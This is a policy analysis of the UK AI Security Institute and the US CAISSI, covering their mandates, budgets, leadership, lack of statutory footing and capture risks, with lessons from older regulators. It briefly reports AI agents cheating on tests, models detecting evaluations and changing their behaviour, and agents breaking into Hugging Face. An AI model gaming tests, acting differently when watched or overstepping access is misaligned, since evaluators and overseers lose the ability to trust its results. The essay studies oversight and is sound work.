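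On November 29, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and had the letter published that afternoon. Byrne (2026) published the transcript of the meeting in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

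The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, issued the same day, explains the feedback loop behind this warning. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce still more capable AI. The process might eventually need no human involvement, though there are reasons it could slow down. Faster progress would leave less time to measure what new models can do and develop protections against misuse.

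Parliament passed no law requiring any of this work, but most of it serves the institute's original purpose of understanding advanced AI and its dangers, so it is not mission creep. Incident response is the hardest case, because managing an emergency would be operational work that a research body does not normally do. So far, the government has asked AISI's staff only to help plan for an emergency.

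### AISI's legal status, leaders and money

AISI has no statutory basis and is part of a government department. The Labour government had planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. That would have put some distance between ministers and its daily work. The bill did not become law, so Kyle could change the institute's remit in 2025 and simply inform Parliament.

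Ministers can also reorganise the departments around AISI. By September 2026 Narayan held posts in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, and in a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent.

The institute has close ties to the prime minister, some of which predate its newest tasks. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. The taskforce leads the government's wider work on AI risks. In November Burnham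 also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

Relations with Parliament have been less smooth. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, an AISI director, that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and heard nothing definite until September. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. This was only one slow reply, but the committee had wanted the meeting to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

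It is unclear whether AISI's resources, including its £66 million a year, have grown as fast as its tasks. In October Narayan still put its technical staff at "over a hundred". The latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

Pre-release testing still depends on the companies' cooperation, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later the White House temporarily stopped such access to new models. In a letter to Byrne on September 23, Narayan (2026) said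 only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Biden's Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and for identifying AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to study new risks and address known harms.

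The institute's mandate began to narrow before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute had removed mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its instructions to outside research partners. The institute had also dropped work on tracing the origin of content, and asked its partners to help reduce "ideological bias" and make America more competitive.

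In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His announcement, listed in the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". The centre took its present name, CAISSI, after President Trump's "super intelligence" order of September 29, 2026.

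CAISSI's duties, as NIST lists them, fall into five groups.

| Function | Official duties |
|---|---|
| Testing | Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; lead unclassified tests for national security risks; develop test methods with other agencies |
| Standards | Write guidelines for measuring and improving security; help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Industry liaison | Serve as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research |
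| Intelligence about rivals | Compare American and adversary systems; track the use of foreign systems and the state of international competition; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Defence of US firms abroad | Oppose foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome; work for American dominance of international standards |

Some duties could go in more than one row. For example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and AISI tested the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use such a test both to learn what attackers will soon be able to do and to see how far a rival country has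 caught up.

The original American institute already did testing and standards work, and it consulted industry through a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. It was also the first chair of an international network of AI institutes, where it sought agreement on common methods, whereas CAISI's official task abroad is to protect American companies from other countries' rules.

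### CAISSI loses leaders and stops publishing

CAISI has little money for its five functions. Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

The US centre has also struggled to keep a director. Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The director of NIST has since run the centre as acting director, alongside his main job. Other staff have also left.

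The centre has also stopped publishing its research, ABC News reports, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer public. The most recent assessment on its website is of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released in June. NIST has still issued draft guidance on measuring how much help a model gives its users, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

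Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced the force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies.

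Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The informal arrangement does not show that anyone has altered a finding, but the halt in publication would make such a change harder for outsiders to detect.

### The bill to put the centre into law

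On June 25, 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the centre a statutory basis and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called its proposed funding of $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million, more than AISI's budget, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but did not want the issue to delay the bill.

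The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would make testing, standards and the study of foreign systems legal duties of the centre. Tests would cover risks to economic as well as national security. The centre would have no power to regulate, and companies would take part voluntarily. No American government, federal or local, could use the information companies shared to regulate the activities it concerned. Publishing test results would be optional, so the bill alone would not end the centre's silence about its results, which Congress later asked about.

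The bill would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. The limit does not apply to ordinary staff. Obernolte tried to remove it but again withdrew his amendment.

CAISI's present duties include opposing foreign regulation. The bill omits this duty but does not forbid such work, and a broad duty to support American leadership in AI might cover some of it. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and would have to be included in interagency White House discussions of AI policy. These would be open, legal channels to the White House, and the centre would remain part of NIST.

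Even if the bill became law, the new section would expire five years later. The bill authorises funding through the 2032 budget year, but if the president signed it in early 2027, the section would lapse before that budget year ended. Congress would also have to appropriate the money separately, because the bill only authorises the $20 million.

The bill does not appear to have become law, and bills that have not been enacted lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In November the centre still had its $10 million allocation and no permanent director. Obernolte has also worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft of a larger AI law that includes the centre. That draft would override many state AI laws, so it could draw the centre into a more divisive argument than its own bill did.

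### Whether subjects narrowed while functions widened

CAISI's stated mandate covers fewer kinds of harm than that of the institute Biden's officials announced. It no longer includes fairness or the labelling of AI-generated content, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" to national security. Its examples of these risks do not include loss of human control, though the centre's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on tests. The mandate also adds foreign influence and international competition as subjects. The centre's functions have widened more clearly, to include intelligence about rivals and the defence of American companies abroad.

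Britain fits only half of this pattern. AISI's functions have grown to include incident planning and a larger role in standards, but its subjects have not narrowed overall. It no longer covers bias, which had never been prominent in its published tests. It has gained a team on crime and begun to write about AI that helps build AI.

The two institutes' new functions also differ in kind. AISI can use much of the same research to test a model, plan for an incident and advise the prime minister. CAISI would need experts in trade and foreign law to oppose other countries' regulations, and this work puts it on the side of the companies whose models it tests. It is hard to tell how much of this work its staff do. The centre's website features technical research and assessments of AI models, and $10 million a year would not pay for much diplomacy as well.

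## Which agency lessons carry over to AI institutes

Politicians gave AISI and CAISSI new functions in 2025 and 2026 and will probably give them more. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of algorithmic fairness programmes in lending, argues that proposals for regulating AI rarely draw on evidence about which regulatory designs work. Older agencies provide some evidence, but most of it comes from bodies that could give orders, which AI institutes usually can't.

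### Few subjects, more expertise

An institute that tests advanced AI models needs specialists. Someone who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus is dangerous usually can't judge its skill at breaking into a network. The institute can afford only a few specialists. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that people with new doctorates who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most American government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Each new subject leaves fewer specialists for the others, so the institute should cover few subjects.

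The last step of the argument is the weak one, because it assumes that the same people must cover the new subject. The best statistics don't support that assumption, because the harm in Carrigan's programme ratings came mainly from conflicting roles, not from extra subjects. Some of an institute's skills also apply to more than one subject. For example, the same software and statistical methods can help test a model's knowledge of biology and its ability to commit fraud. The argument is therefore a good reason not to give one specialist several unrelated subjects. It is also a better reason to question CAISI's duty to defend American companies abroad than to keep fraud out of AISI's remit.

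Adding subjects to an institute's remit might improve its judgement. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of a "monoculture" in which the few qualified evaluators often share friends, careers and ideas about risk with the staff of the companies they test. Psychologists or fraud investigators hired to cover new subjects would come from outside that group.

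### Dropping disputed work

Another argument for a narrow remit is that a body that gives up disputed work should have fewer enemies and last longer. Opponents of one part of a body's work may attack the whole body, as they did with the AHCPR and CISA.

The histories support the first half of this argument better than the second. The Office of Technology Assessment only gave advice, and Congress closed it anyway. AHRQ faced new attempts to abolish it long after it stopped writing guidelines. Boin and colleagues also found that adding or removing purposes had no clear effect on survival.

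An AI institute can also make new opponents by narrowing its mandate. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a focus on catastrophe puts the developers' agenda ahead of harms that already happen daily. Their example is a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only against an imminent catastrophe, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. People harmed by a biased hiring tool would get nothing from an institute with that remit and have little reason to defend its budget. The National Transportation Safety Board has survived partly because the families of crash victims campaign for its work.

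### A few companies and one tester

ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This backing is useful to such a small body, but OpenAI also makes models that the centre is supposed to test.

The argument about capture is that an institute works closely with only a few developers, which hold most of the information it needs and employ most of the people it might hire. Staff who hear mainly from these companies will come to see risks as the companies do, so their findings will tilt towards the industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all of them.

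A company may gain from capturing a body that can't approve or forbid anything, because a test result can be valuable even if it has no legal force. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, on which Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. A high place on the ranking was good publicity, even though it authorised nothing.

Institutes also depend on companies for access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe too hard risk losing access. An institute's staff might soften a report to keep access to the next model, even if nobody at the company asked them to. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that would not be capture, because the industry did nothing to bring it about, but the public would be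 just as badly informed. Rivalry between developers gives some protection, since each would complain if a competitor got an easier test, but they would be less likely to complain if the tests became easier for everyone.

The reply would be much weaker if the American centre could issue licences. The draft law by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have it license *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that would check frontier models for catastrophic risks. An evaluator would then need the centre's approval to do business. The centre would both license these organizations and run its own evaluations, a combination that Kalkar and colleagues recommend against because of the conflict of interest.

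Pressure could also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, predicts that teachers, lawyers, health workers and media companies will lobby for rules that protect their jobs. These groups have less reason to lobby a body that only tests models.

### A statute before a wider mission

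When no law defines an institute's remit, ministers or a president can change it at will, and a wider mission gives more people a reason to want it changed. In the survival studies, agencies with a statute tended to last longer, and those that changed their mission just before a new law fared worse than those that waited. Supporters of a statute therefore argue that an institute should get one first and expand later.

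Recent events in Washington make the first premise plausible. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on a report in The Information, describes a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and neither step required a vote.

Legislators may choose the wrong remit and then be slow to correct it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold for computing power, because the boundary moves as models get new tools and permissions. A law written around the chatbots of 2023 might not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The EPA's detailed waste statutes caused a similar problem.

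Legislators could avoid some of this by stating a broad purpose in the statute and letting ministers amend a list of subjects with parliament's approval. Broad wording is risky for an American regulator, because courts may refuse to read major powers into it. It is safer for a body that only tests and advises and doesn't claim power over anyone.

Waiting for a statute can also delay useful work, since neither country has passed one. If AISI had refused new work until it had one, it would not now be helping to plan for incidents that have already begun.

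### Where the comparison breaks down

The largest difference between AI institutes and most of the agencies in the historical record is that the institutes cannot compel companies to cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that a company will act if the institute's assessment differs from its own. Even the weaker agencies often had better access to what they needed to examine. The Bureau of Standards could get a packet of battery additive without Jess Ritchie's permission, and the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence. An AI institute can get a model without the developer's permission only if its weights are open.

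Because so few companies develop frontier models, it also matters more when one refuses to cooperate. Accident investigators could still do most of their work if one airline stopped cooperating, but an institute that lost access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic would be unable to test many of the most advanced systems. In September 2026, both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. That could improve testing, but it also lets companies choose their testers. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun.

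In the battery dispute, the threat of losing missile engineers helped the director of the Bureau of Standards keep his job. AI specialists are also hard to replace, but the lesson is different for an AI institute because many of them can double their pay by moving to industry. The institute could lose its expertise even if its mandate, budget and name stayed the same.

The lessons about reputation apply less well to secret work. Officials work hard for the respect of other experts only if those experts can see what they do, and AI institutes should keep some test results secret, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon. More of their work may become secret. Khlaaf (2025), the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI.

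AI models also differ from drugs and aeroplanes because they can respond to being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's inner workings does not solve this. An institute therefore has to keep inventing better tests. If a government narrowed the institute's remit to routine testing, it would soon have tests it couldn't trust.

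Finally, the institutes are only three years old. Each has survived one change of governing party, though with a new name and a changed remit. Neither has reached the age of about five, when the risk of closure peaked in the American data.

### Borrowing from drugs, nuclear power and aviation

Researchers began looking to older regulators for ideas well before AI institutes had a record of their own. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined *approval regulation*, which requires a company to run experiments and then get a licence before it can sell its product. They found that it fits frontier AI badly in several ways. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers and customers can change a model or connect it to new tools after release, so it is hard to say exactly what the government has approved. Experts disagree about which harms are possible,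 let alone how likely they are. Harm can also spread far beyond the model's user, and many companies may be involved in building and deploying the model.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They think governments could learn from other AI regulation and from better tests, which might remove some of the obstacles. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and recommends that governments seriously consider approval, but it also lists preparations they should make first. On either view, an institute without legal powers has useful work to do on tests, because no regulator could run an approval system without reliable ones.

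The FDA's record with AI shows that the lessons depend heavily on the product being regulated. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that by early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. None used generative AI, which produces text or images. The paper rates the FDA's accountability as strong because the agency publishes its reasons and can withdraw a device. This is one author's rating, and it applies to narrow tools whose performance reviewers can still check.

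Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw more on older regulators' methods of measurement than on their legal powers. They want AI tests that predict what happens in real use, as drug trials and crash tests try to do, and better reporting of harm after release. They argue that generative AI is harder to test because people use it for almost anything, it can answer the same question differently each time, and some of its effects may appear only after months of conversation.

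Harvey Wiley began his "poison squad" experiments in 1902, in a chemistry bureau that could not forbid any product. It is therefore a mistake to place them inside an agency that grew out of the 1938 Act. Wiley's bureau is a closer precedent for an AI institute than the modern FDA is, because it produced evidence first and gained its powers later.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is software with many uses, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, make a bold proposal easier to discuss, or show that a method that worked for uranium would fail for software.

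A small, fairly new group of these works covers domestic safety regulation, using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models. Several propose a single outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise. Others would have private auditors check companies' security and management and a public body run the most safety-critical model tests, similar to what AISI does now. Hatz calls these studies quite optimistic. Their optimism is easier to justify by the two agencies' legal powers than by their records. The FAA's clear safety mandate and technical experts did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

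Comparisons with regulatory agencies are more reliable for warning AI institutes of problems than for giving them a design to copy. A warning can apply even if the two have only one feature in common, such as dependence on a company's own staff for information, but copying a design works only if most of the important conditions match.

### Design options and the evidence for them

*Keeping testing and promotion in separate organisations* has the strongest support, from Carrigan's ratings and from the Japanese nuclear regulator's failure before Fukushima. The FAA's later history shows that separation is not enough by itself. FAS proposes combining the two roles in a national AI laboratory, which an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would look for security risks in AI models and help promote American AI exports. FAS argues that outside status would keep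 the laboratory objective, but its funding would come from a government sponsor that would want good news about American products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a safer kind of promotion, in which AISI would help British firms that test AI and the national accreditation service would decide which of them to certify.

The survival statistics give fairly good support to the lesson that an AI institute should have a statutory purpose, though they can't show that statutes caused agencies to survive. A statutory purpose protects a body better from sudden abolition than from a loss of funding, and losing its funding was enough to close the Office of Technology Assessment.

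The evidence for *a duty to publish* comes from individual cases, but they are persuasive. CAISSI was free to stop releasing its assessments, and Burnham was free to keep the AISI directors' warning private. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a way to publish without revealing secrets. The company and an oversight body would see a full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would be especially useful to an institute that can't demand access, since a company that withheld information could not claim a clean result. But a company that expects an embarrassing report may refuse the test.

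*A protected budget* could come from a multi-year grant or from fees. Kalkar and colleagues prefer to fund private evaluators through compulsory fees, paid into a common fund whose administrator would choose who tests which company. They want to avoid the system that failed before 2008, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere for a better rating. One of their models is the FDA's user fees, but the industry helps to negotiate the terms. An institute funded by only a few companies would be more exposed to their influence. If five developers paid equal shares, each would provide 20% of the budget. There is little evidence on whether fees encourage capture, so a multi-year grant is the more cautious choice.

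*Ranked objectives* have support from theory and a few examples, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's focus on its insurance fund. Britain's experiment with a secondary growth objective for financial regulators is too recent to judge. A ranking would most help an institute that had to both promote and test AI, because staff would know which goal to sacrifice if the two conflicted. It would help less in choosing between testing for cyberattack risks and testing for biological weapons risks, because both serve the same goal.

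*Scheduled reviews of scope* are a sensible idea but have the least evidence behind them. Weidinger and colleagues describe how car safety focused first on drivers' mistakes, then on the design of the car, and in Europe later expanded to include pedestrians and cyclists. An AI institute's idea of a dangerous model will probably change faster. The EPA's staff showed in 1987 that such a review can find neglected risks, but Congress did not have to act on their findings. A review should also be separate from any decision about whether the institute continues to exist. The five-year expiry date in the House bill would tie the two together.

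### A worked case: adding a new harm

Suppose an institute has 100 staff, of whom 80 are researchers in four teams of 20. The teams study biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and safeguards. A minister asks the institute to also study psychological harm from long use of chatbots, such as emotional dependence. The work needs the equivalent of 12 full-time researchers, and the minister offers no new money.

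The institute could share the work among its existing teams, replace 12 of its researchers with specialists in a separate division, or ask the minister to give the subject to a health agency and lend that agency two researchers to run the tests.

| Arrangement | Research time left for the old subjects | Researchers with two subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Existing teams share the work | 68 full-time posts | 80 |
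| Separate division | 68 full-time posts | 0 |
| Health agency leads | 78 full-time posts | 0 |

Sharing the work among existing staff takes as much time from the old subjects as a new division would, 15%, and leaves the institute with no specialist in the new subject. A virologist who spends six hours a week studying chatbots and loneliness is unlikely to become good at it. In the simple model of career incentives, adding a second, unrelated task also reduces a person's total effort by a third. Sharing would make more sense if the new subject were fraud by AI agents, because the cyber team's skills would be useful for both cyber and fraud work.

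Researchers studying psychological harm may have to follow users for months, with ethical approval and clinical advice, whereas they can run many cyber tests on a computer in days. Few people do this work at present. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that by December 2023 less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. A separate division could hire psychologists and judge them by their own profession's standards, while still using the institute's software and its access to unreleased models. Its managers would have to stop it from drifting away from the other teams, and a political attack on the division could still hurt the whole institute, as the attack on CISA's election work hurt that agency.

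A health agency would already have clinicians, and perhaps the power to act on their findings. But it would have no relationship with the AI developers, and it might give the subject lower priority than hospitals and medicines. The agency and the AI institute would need a written agreement on who chooses the tests, who sees the confidential results and who publishes. Creating a new body instead would take too long. FAS estimates that recent American laboratories of the kind it proposes took about 18 months to set up. At the rate AISI has measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about twelvefold in that time.

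The health agency is the best choice if it wants the job and can spare ten people. Otherwise, the institute should form a separate division, but only after the minister has either funded the 12 posts or said publicly which existing work should shrink.
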